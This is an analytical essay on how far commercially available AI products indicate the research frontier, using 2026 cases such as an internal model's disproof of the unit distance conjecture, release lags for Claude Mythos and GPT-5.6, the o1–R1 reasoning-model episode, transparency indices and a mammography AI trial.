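# Whether commercially available AI techniques indicate the research frontier

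## What is being inferred from what

Forecasters, regulators and researchers often judge the frontier of AI research by commercially available systems, because very few people outside the companies that train the largest models can observe the frontier directly. A system is commercially available if ordinary customers can get it by subscription, purchase or download, or through a programming interface, which lets their own software call it. The research frontier is the most advanced AI techniques and models that exist anywhere at a given date, published or not. How well the available systems indicate the frontier depends on which systems people look at and what they infer from them.

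### The unit distance result

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem, which dates from 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős showed that a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more, about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model's proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014.

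Nine outside mathematicians checked the argument and published a simplified version. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains that Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The natural way to generalise it is to pick one richer number system and let the points spread further and further out, but this gains nothing. The model instead kept the size limit on the points fixed and moved through an infinite sequence of increasingly complex number systems. It generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and thought that no earlier AI proof had come close.

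Customers could not use this model, but they could pay to use GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and that the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6%. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way so that people can compare models. Those scores were good for their time, but they gave outsiders little reason to expect that an unreleased OpenAI model was about to settle one of the best-known problems in combinatorics.

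Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, later gave the same problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that had been on sale since February, without internet access. They ran it inside a harness, software that has many copies of a model propose strategies, criticize each other's proposals, merge the ones that survive and carry notes on failed attempts into the next round. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system had produced a 22-page draft and independently reached the central architecture of OpenAI's proof.

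A rediscovery is weaker evidence than a discovery, because the Google team picked the problem after OpenAI had shown that it could be solved. This matters a good deal here because, without the model's proof, nobody had a particular reason to look for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, believes that a group of human experts with the right mix of backgrounds would also have found it, given comparable time, but nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group either. Still, the run suggests that a good part of the ability was already on the market in May, in a model that needed the right elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and supporting software that people use to draw out what a model can do.

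### Five levels of "most advanced"

"The most advanced AI" can mean at least five things, depending on who has access to it.

Published research is open to everyone and consists mostly of methods and measurements. Researchers may publish a method years before anyone sells it, or a company may sell products built with a method it never publishes. *Stellar Colosseum* is an intermediate case, because Google had already built the paper's workflow into Antigravity, one of its own products, by the time the paper appeared in September 2026.

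Internal models are trained models that only the company that made them uses. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that the world's most advanced systems will first exist as internal models, and that a growing number may stay internal for as long as they are in use. They reason that a company that can use its best model for its own AI research may gain more by keeping the model than by selling it, and that secrecy protects the company's lead. They acknowledge that the public knows little about internal use, so their argument is based on companies' incentives and few observations.

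OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published in September, reports that an internal system proved that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026) that the internal model's best pass rate on a selected set of open mathematical problems is close to 48%, almost three times the best rate of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest product. A month later, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which contains further results from an internal model that the company was still working to release.

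In a restricted release, a company gives access only to selected outside organisations. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their latest models because they were so effective at cyber offence and defence. The chosen organisations could use the models to patch security holes first. Restricted release can also be a brief stage before commercial release. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations had the model on the first day, and all paying ChatGPT users were to get it within days.

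General release makes a model available to anyone who pays or, for some models, to everyone. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run on their own machines, so its maker cannot later withdraw it.

The models that most people and firms use are often some way behind the best one on general release. OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. Techzine reported that paying subscribers had access to Sol, while free users got Terra, which cost half as much as Sol per unit of text. Luna cost a fifth as much as Sol, which gives a firm with millions of documents to process a reason to choose it. Someone who judges AI by a free chatbot, or by a tool their employer picked on price, is not seeing the best model on sale, let alone the frontier.

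### Techniques, models and products

A technique is a method that one group can describe and another can copy. Companies rely heavily on two techniques to make current models. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for outputs that score well, such as correct answers to mathematical problems. A model is the particular, very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training produces. A product is what the customer gets, a model together with an interface, tools, safeguards, usage limits and a price. Stix and colleagues also use "AI system" for a model together with components such as its prompts and the databases it can consult, since these strongly affect what it can do.

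People often blur these distinctions. OpenAI (2026) explains in the system card for GPT-5.5, a safety report that accompanies the model, that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model run with a setting that uses extra computation in parallel on each answer. So one model supports two products, which differ by a technique. A single product can also run on different models. As Sexton notes, products such as Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw are platforms that connect a model to a computer's functions, and that model is sometimes a frontier model and sometimes not. A company may therefore launch a new product without a new model.

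Each of the three also provides a different kind of evidence. Anyone can test a model on general release, but the test reveals little about how its makers trained it, and OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 without disclosing its architecture or parameter count. A paper describes a technique but may not show whether anyone has applied it at full scale. In May 2026 OpenAI published the proof and an abridged record of the model's reasoning, from which mathematicians could learn a lot about that one result but very little about how to build a model that could produce it.

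### Two inferences

One inference from commercial products is that the research frontier is at least as advanced as they are. If a company sells a model that can do a certain task, then AI that can do the task exists, regardless of what companies keep private. This inference assumes only that the product does what its seller claims, which buyers and independent testers can often check. If they test a model carelessly, they may underestimate how advanced the frontier is, but that is an error on the cautious side.

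The other inference is that if a capability is not on sale, it does not exist. This sets an upper limit on the frontier, and it requires much more to be true. Release has to be fast enough that the release lag, the time between a model's first use inside the company and its general availability, can be ignored. It also has to be complete, so that everything a company can do ends up in something it sells. Anyone who argued on 19 May 2026 that no AI could settle a problem of this standing, because no AI on the market had done so, would have been proved wrong the next day. It is also hard to establish that nothing on sale can do the task. Until someone put Gemini 3.1 Pro in the right harness, its customers could not know how close it could come.

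The two are easy to confuse because both start from the same list of products. Sexton's memo, though careful, is a good example. It defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable at a given time and names seven, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All seven were on general release. The same page mentions newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI had limited to selected organisations, but none of them is on the list. The memo came out on 15 May, five days before OpenAI announced the unit distance result. Its list was a reasonable guide to the strongest models a legislator could try, but it left out the most capable models, which belonged there under the memo's own definition.

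Announcements about internal models do not fully fill the gap, because companies choose what to announce. Wood points out that the unit distance result leaves out all the times an AI claimed to have a proof and was wrong. A single success is enough to disprove a claimed limit on what a model can do, but it does not show how often the model fails. OpenAI partly addressed this objection in October by publishing, alongside its new results, figures on how many problems it had attempted.

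### Who relies on them

Forecasters fit trend lines to the scores of released models, for example on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. They usually treat a model's release date as the date its capabilities were first achieved. A constant lag between the two dates would only shift the trend line later, leaving its slope correct. A lag that grows or shrinks also distorts the slope, which forecasters rely on when they extrapolate.

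Some laws tie a duty to the "state of the art". An official who judges that level by the products on sale is relying on one of the two inferences, perhaps without noticing which. Other laws single out "frontier models". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, says that the phrase's meaning is not self-evident, and that a law that left it undefined would make some companies too cautious and let others break the rules by accident. A definition based on the models on the market might miss those that only their makers can use.

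Readers of evaluation studies must make a longer chain of inferences. A study records how certain models did on certain tasks, with whatever prompts and tools the researchers gave them. During the publication lag, the time between testing a model and publishing the result, companies go on releasing new models. A reader who turns "these models failed" into "AI cannot do this" has generalized from the models in the study to all models on sale, and from there to all models that exist. Results from Lin and colleagues illustrate how far off the first generalization alone can be. On TCS-Bench, a benchmark of 300 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% when they asked it directly. The same model proved 54.0% inside their harness, and GPT-5.6 Pro, a newer model from a competitor, proved 68.0% without a harness.

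## How long techniques take to move between papers and products

Techniques move between papers and products in both directions. The move can take anything from a few months to decades.

### From paper to product

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives two estimates of how long AI capabilities take to come into wide use. Medical AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need three to five more years before hospitals use them widely, because regulators must approve them, hospitals must fit them into their routines and doctors must learn to work with them. AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release.

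The estimate for medical systems starts at a research result, while the one for coding assistants starts at a product launch. Both end at widespread use, which comes later than the first sale. A medical system may be on the market for much of its three to five years, because approval is the only one of the three steps that normally has to happen before a hospital can buy it.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish methods, products, early adoption and adaptation, and argue that each stage has its own speed limits. Narayanan gives an example of each in a set of slides based on the essay. Large language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who build simple apps with it are early adopters. Adaptation, which might bring extreme personalization, comes last and often requires organisations or laws to change.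 Only the delay between method and product bears directly on whether the market indicates the research frontier, but most public argument about the speed of AI concerns the two later stages.

As evidence of delay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey they conducted with colleagues of about 50 applications that predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistics, mainly regression on a few hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the network design behind current language models, so these products are a poor guide to current AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the delay largely to safety. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate when its maker tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

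AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, objects that this evidence comes from the most cautious buyers, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the software to its records and train its staff, whereas a doctor can get a second opinion from a chatbot just by typing. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a guide in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two surveys evidently measure different things, and neither establishes how much medicine depends on AI.

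The AI Futures Project has the better argument on the narrower question of what products indicate about the frontier, because the relevant product is the most advanced one on sale, even if few people have bought it. The survey of risk-prediction tools is still useful for showing which parts of the market to leave out.

Adoption figures are often cited in this argument, and they show that individuals have taken up AI quickly and firms more slowly. Anthropic (2025) reported that 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* found that 62% of Americans surveyed in May 2026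 said they used generative AI at work or in their personal lives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 57% of those firms used it in three or fewer functions.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains why such numbers have not ended the dispute. Those who expect slow diffusion reply that it should be measured by deep integration into the economy rather than by sign-ups. Those who expect fast diffusion answer that electricity also took decades to raise productivity measurably, and that AI is spreading much faster than electricity did.

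Both sides' figures are weak evidence about the frontier because they count users, most of whom do not choose the best model available to them. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In the same guide, they accept that companies can now put new capabilities into products almost instantly, which the AI Futures Project would not dispute. The two camps largely agree about the gap between method and product for general-purpose models, but disagree about what happens afterwards.

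### A mammography trial, 2021 to 2026

The timeline is different in medicine, and a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how the time is spent. In the trial's control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, Transpara version 1.7, a commercial product from ScreenPoint Medical, first scored each examination for risk. The score determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them.

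*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. This was 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial showed, as it was designed to, that the interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, but it did not establish that AI reduced the rate.

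These results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman entered the trial. Enrolment took 20 months. The researchers then had to wait up to two years to see which women developed cancer, and analysis and publication took about another year. They had published other outcomes earlier, but better software could not have shortened the wait for the main one.

Meanwhile, ScreenPoint made a new version, 2.1, available for clinical use in December 2024, around the time follow-up of the last women ended and 13 months before the results came out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018, using records of which women were later found to have cancer.

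| Share given the highest risk score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening (737) | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers (200) | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| False alarms by radiologists (3,071) | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations (117,709) | 10.1% | 10.7% |

Version 2.1 was better overall than version 1.7. Given two randomly chosen examinations, one with a cancer found at screening and one without, version 2.1 ranks the cancer higher 97.6% of the time, compared with 94.9% for version 1.7. But among cancers, the gain in top scores was confined to those that radiologists had already found without AI. Among interval cancers, 23 rose to the highest score and 24 fell from it, so the total barely changed. Version 2.1 also gave its highest score to more of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. It would therefore not necessarily match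 or improve on the trial's results, and someone would have to test it in use to learn how it changes screening.

The technique behind the software was public well before the trial ended. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, a paper from January 2021 on version 1.5, describes two convolutional neural networks, a standard design for analysing images. One detects calcifications and the other soft-tissue lesions, and the software combines their findings into a score from 1 to 10. Larsen and colleagues relay the company's much vaguer description of version 2.1, which mentions a changed architecture, more varied training data and updated sampling techniques. The published method came first, then the product, and solid evidence of what the product did for patients followed years later, so someone reading the *Lancet* paper in January 2026 learned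 how well software from 2021 had worked.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models took the opposite route. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI put o1-preview on sale, the first widely available model trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the announcement, reported among other results that the full version of o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, at the first attempt. GPT-4o, the company's previous flagship, solved 12%.

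OpenAI disclosed much less about method in the announcement. It said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time to think, but not what it had rewarded, on which problems, or with which algorithm. Customers paid for the model's reasoning but saw only a summary of it, and OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest.

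Outsiders tried to work out o1's method from published research. Two popular guesses were that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, and that OpenAI had trained it with a second model that graded each step. The guesses were reasonable, and OpenAI had published a paper in 2023 on grading individual steps.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offered a preview of its own reasoning model on its chat site on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview, and it also came without a paper. The paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, followed in January 2025 together with an open-weight model. It describes a surprisingly simple procedure. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and gave it problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, and fixed rules scored each attempt for a correct final answer and a proper format. Training then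 made the attempts that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely. If rᵢ is the score of attempt i, the training signal for that attempt is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

DeepSeek gave the first version, R1-Zero, no human examples of reasoning to imitate and did not grade its intermediate steps. During training, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and it began to write longer solutions and recheck its work. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples at the start and further rounds of training, partly to make the reasoning readable. R1 scored 79.8%, about level with the version of o1 that OpenAI was then selling. DeepSeek also tried tree search and step-by-step grading, but reported that it could not get either to work well at scale.

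For a little over four months, anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could use a technique that no public paper adequately explained. OpenAI had developed it some time before releasing it, so the research frontier was even further ahead of published work. Some parts of the technique were already public. Google researchers had published work on prompting models to reason step by step in 2022, and DeepSeek had described its group-scoring algorithm in February 2024, in a paper on a much smaller mathematical model. But no published method for combining them had been shown to work at this scale. Competitors learned from the launch of o1 that such a method existed, which is valuable to know when deciding what research to fund.

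DeepSeek showed in its paper that one fairly simple method is enough to reach o1's level, but not that OpenAI used the same method. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that month that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement confirms that the methods overlap, but not by how much.

### Companies are disclosing less

DeepSeek's paper ended the secrecy in this case, but there is some evidence that leading companies are becoming less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

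The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change. The researchers replaced or tightened many indicators in 2025, and they added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. Much of the rise in 2024 also came from a change in procedure. The researchers asked companies to submit reports that year, and many companies used them to disclose information for the first time.

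Other details in the index are stronger evidence that companies are disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, although IBM and Writer improved. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

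However, the index is only a rough guide to secrecy about techniques, because most of its indicators cover other things, such as how companies pay data workers or handle users' data. DeepSeek, for example, scored just 32 in the year it published the R1 method.

Companies' decisions about what to publish are more direct evidence. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, data and training method from its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and had made approval to publish harder to get. One staff member told the newspaper that they could not imagine Google publishing the transformer now, as its researchers did in 2017. The accounts of DeepMind come from a few people at one company and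 do not show how many papers it delayed. But six months is a long delay in this field, since DeepSeek matched o1 less than six months after o1 went on sale.

### What buyers can and cannot learn

Companies can keep a technique secret while selling its results because customers of a closed model only send text to the company's servers and receive text back, and many training methods could produce the same answers. In the autumn of 2024, a customer could measure o1's accuracy on any exam and see that it took longer on harder problems, but could not tell from this whether OpenAI had rewarded correct final answers or graded each step.

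A buyer can learn more by downloading an open-weight model. The files show the architecture and the number of parameters, but they do not include the training data or the rules used to score the model's attempts. Without the paper, the most important parts of a training method like R1's would therefore remain hidden.

However, a buyer may be able to copy a capability without understanding where it came from. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate the outputs of another. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning produced with R1's help, to train smaller models that other companies had released. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the AIME, although DeepSeek had not trained it with reinforcement learning. Sellers therefore have a practical reason to hide a model's reasoning, which is the most useful part for an imitator.

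### Where the market trails research and where it leads

Commercial products lag behind published research where a regulator, a hospital or a court has to trust a technique before anyone can rely on it. Examples include image analysis for cancer screening and the risk scores that still use regression. Driverless vehicles face a similar delay. The experts whose forecasts Bengio and colleagues cite expect only limited deployment in 2030 because of regulation, infrastructure and cultural resistance. The delay in these fields ranges from several years to decades, so the best product on sale is poor evidence of what researchers can do.

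Techniques for general-purpose language models can reach customers quickly, even when they begin in a paper. DeepSeek introduced its group-scoring algorithm in a paper on a small model and used it in a flagship release eleven months later. Techniques in the software that supports models reach products about as fast. Google had already built the workflow of *Stellar Colosseum* into a product when the paper appeared.

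Commercial products are most likely to be ahead of public research in how the best general-purpose models are trained. Developers can update these models on their own servers without customers installing anything, and they lose part of their advantage if they explain their methods. The four months between o1 and R1 are a single case, which is too little to estimate the usual lead. That lead ended when it did because a competitor, DeepSeek, rediscovered enough of the method and published it. If DeepSeek hadn't published, customers would have gone on using reasoning models from both companies while the public literature offered mostly guesses about how they worked.

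## When models were finished and when they were released

Outsiders could use o1 while they tried to work out how OpenAI had trained it. Before September 2024, only OpenAI's staff and invited testers could use it, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement how long that period had lasted. This earlier wait is the release lag, and it determines how old the best model on the market is on the day it goes on sale.

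Measuring any lag between a model's completion and its release requires a start date, but a model has no single day on which it is finished. Developers complete pretraining, move on to reinforcement learning, and let staff try early versions while later training continues. Employees who use a model in February and customers who buy it in April may therefore have different versions. The company spends part of any lag completing the model, and only during the rest is it holding back a model it could already sell.

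### The dated cases

The table gives the dates that developers have disclosed for some well-documented models. A model counts as generally released even if customers could use it only on an expensive plan.

| Model | First internal use | Announcement | Restricted release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | before February 2019 | 14 February 2019 | – | 5 November 2019 |
| GPT-4 | training ended August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | a few researchers, in secret | 14 March 2023 |
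| Voice Engine | late 2022 | 29 March 2024 | late 2023 | none within a year of the announcement |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | before July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | – | "several months" away, according to OpenAI |
| Google's Olympiad model | before July 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | weaker version, 1 August 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | none |
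| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | before June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 (Mythos 5) | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) |
| GPT-5.6 | before late June 2026 | late June 2026 | late June 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | before September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | planned for the following days |

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, saying it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further improvement. In November 2022 it launched ChatGPT on an older model, so much of the public was introduced to AI through a model that OpenAI had already surpassed. Rachel Freedman, a researcher who had early access to GPT-4, recalled on the Alignment Forum that the early-access programme probably had five to ten members, who had to sign an agreement not to reveal that it existed. Microsoft also put GPT-4 into a preview of its Bing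 search engine in February 2023 but confirmed this only five weeks later, on the day of OpenAI's announcement, so some people had been using the most advanced model available without knowing which model it was.

OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording, in late 2022. It began testing the model with selected partners about a year later and announced it in March 2024. A year after that, it had still not made voice cloning generally available because of the risk of impersonation. But OpenAI had for some time been using Voice Engine to produce the preset voices in ChatGPT, so customers already had a product built on the model, without its most powerful function.

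In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. OpenAI said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Within two weeks, Google released a related model, Deep Think, to its highest-paying subscribers. This version answered faster but reached only the bronze standard in Google's own tests. Google gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians. In November, about four months after the announcements, DeepSeek published an open-weight model, DeepSeekMath-V2. It reported that this model had also reached the gold standard on the 2025 problems, although the problems and solutions had been public for months by then.

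Companies were withholding models well before 2026. Google described its language model PaLM in a paper in April 2022 but did not offer outside developers access until March 2023. Until ChatGPT made language models a large consumer business, it was fairly ordinary for a company to publish a paper about a model that nobody outside it could use. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that its developer did not at first release to the public at all, but he overlooks Voice Engine and much of Google's earlier work, including PaLM.

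### Mythos Preview and its successors

Claude Mythos Preview is the most precisely dated case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026. Before that, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, the first of its kind at the company, to check that the model would not damage its own systems. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for use in cybersecurity.

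Anthropic said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability would help both defenders and attackers. Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it has adopted for itself, did not require it to withhold the model. The restriction was therefore a judgement about one model, and nobody could have predicted it from the published rules.

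Customers first got access to a model of this class on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Anthropic released a newer model that day in two configurations with the same weights. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, and Fable 5, which is on general sale with extra safeguards. Anthropic also reports "extensive internal use" of the newer model before its release, so its staff had probably moved on to a more capable model before customers could use one comparable to Mythos Preview.

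The 15 weeks do not apply to everything the model can do. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, programs that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some other subjects. When a classifier detects such a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. If the request comes from a developer's own software, it is blocked by default. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is far ahead of both. Testing Fable 5 on hacking problems would therefore reveal little about the underlying model's abilities. Anthropic says it made the classifiers broad to launch sooner and planned to make them more precise later, so customers got the model earlier but could use less of what it can do.

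### Governments and the release date

By the summer of 2026 the US government was also affecting when models came out. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in late June and said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned a broader launch, according to the newsletter Latent Space. The Commerce Department approved general release after the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, according to the AI news site The Decoder. The model went on general sale on 9 July, after a hold of about two weeks. OpenAI criticized the hold, saying it kept the best tools from developers and companies.

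A June 2026 executive order allows developers to give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before broad release. The Next Web (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the order expressly does not authorise licensing or prior approval. If most leading developers take part, a few weeks of government access may become a normal part of the release lag.

Safety testing can also make the lag look shorter. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August for more testing, which lengthened the wait for customers. But OpenAI says in the model's system card that it now requires an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff may use a model like Astra. This delays first internal use, which is when the measured lag starts, even though the model has existed for just as long.

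### Available to whom?

Most dates in the table are for customers in the United States. The most systematic comparison with other places is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

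The delays rarely affected the best model. In the UK, none affected a model while it ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU had one such case, when Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could use the model through Anthropic's API from the first day. A European who judged the frontier by the best model on sale would therefore have been only slightly worse informed than an American.

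GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. Products that handled images, sound or live video faced greater obstacles than those that handled text. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Euronews (2026) presented the whole 11% as the result of EU data protection rules, which these figures do not fully support. GovAI also had to infer the causes from public sources, and a company that dislikes a regulation has some reason to blame it for a delay.

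GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period, and officials could not yet enforce them.

Delays became less common over time, perhaps because the companies built up legal departments and regulators clarified how data protection law applied to language models. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no generally released model that came late to the EU or the UK. It found several that had been released only to selected organisations, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Cyber. Since the study measures delay against the US, it would not count a model as delayed if ordinary American customers could not get it either. The measured rate of delay could therefore fall while the gap between what companies have and what the public can buy grows.

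On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The ban included foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic responded by suspending access to both models, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. During those 18 days, someone who inferred the frontier from Anthropic's products would have wrongly concluded that it had moved backwards.

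GovAI concludes that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. G7 leaders seem to have reached a similar view, since they reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee their own access, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. Commercial availability is an even weaker guide to the frontier in mainland China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models at all.

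### Reasons to release and reasons to wait

Companies may not keep selling their best models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at a leading AI company. They asked what the researchers expected companies to do with models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or what governments did.

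The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for participants who expected advanced coding or research systems to be "increasingly reserved" for companies or governments. That is a weaker prediction, since a company could reserve more of its systems and still sell many of them. Neither figure represents the field, because the researchers invited 182 people, partly by asking participants to suggest others, and most did not take part. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the counts.

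| Reason to keep a model internal | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | 12 | Need for revenue and investment | 10 |
| Limited computing power | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and fear of copying | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Value of specialised uses outside the company | 4 |
| | | Secrets leak anyway | 3 |

The events of 2026 give the most support to the explanation that companies release models because they need revenue. One participant, a startup founder, argued that companies that must raise another $20 billion every year have to show investors growing sales. Anthropic announced that it would not generally release Mythos Preview, but nine weeks later it had a model of the same class on general sale. OpenAI complained publicly about a two-week delay. Neither company seemed to want to keep its best model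 to itself, although both may have had stronger ones in development.

Companies most often attribute release delays to safety testing, which probably accounts for much of the wait for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview. It is also the reason that sounds best in public. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview partners to cybersecurity work, which fits its explanation. But serving a few partners also takes far fewer chips than serving the public, and outsiders cannot tell how much that mattered.

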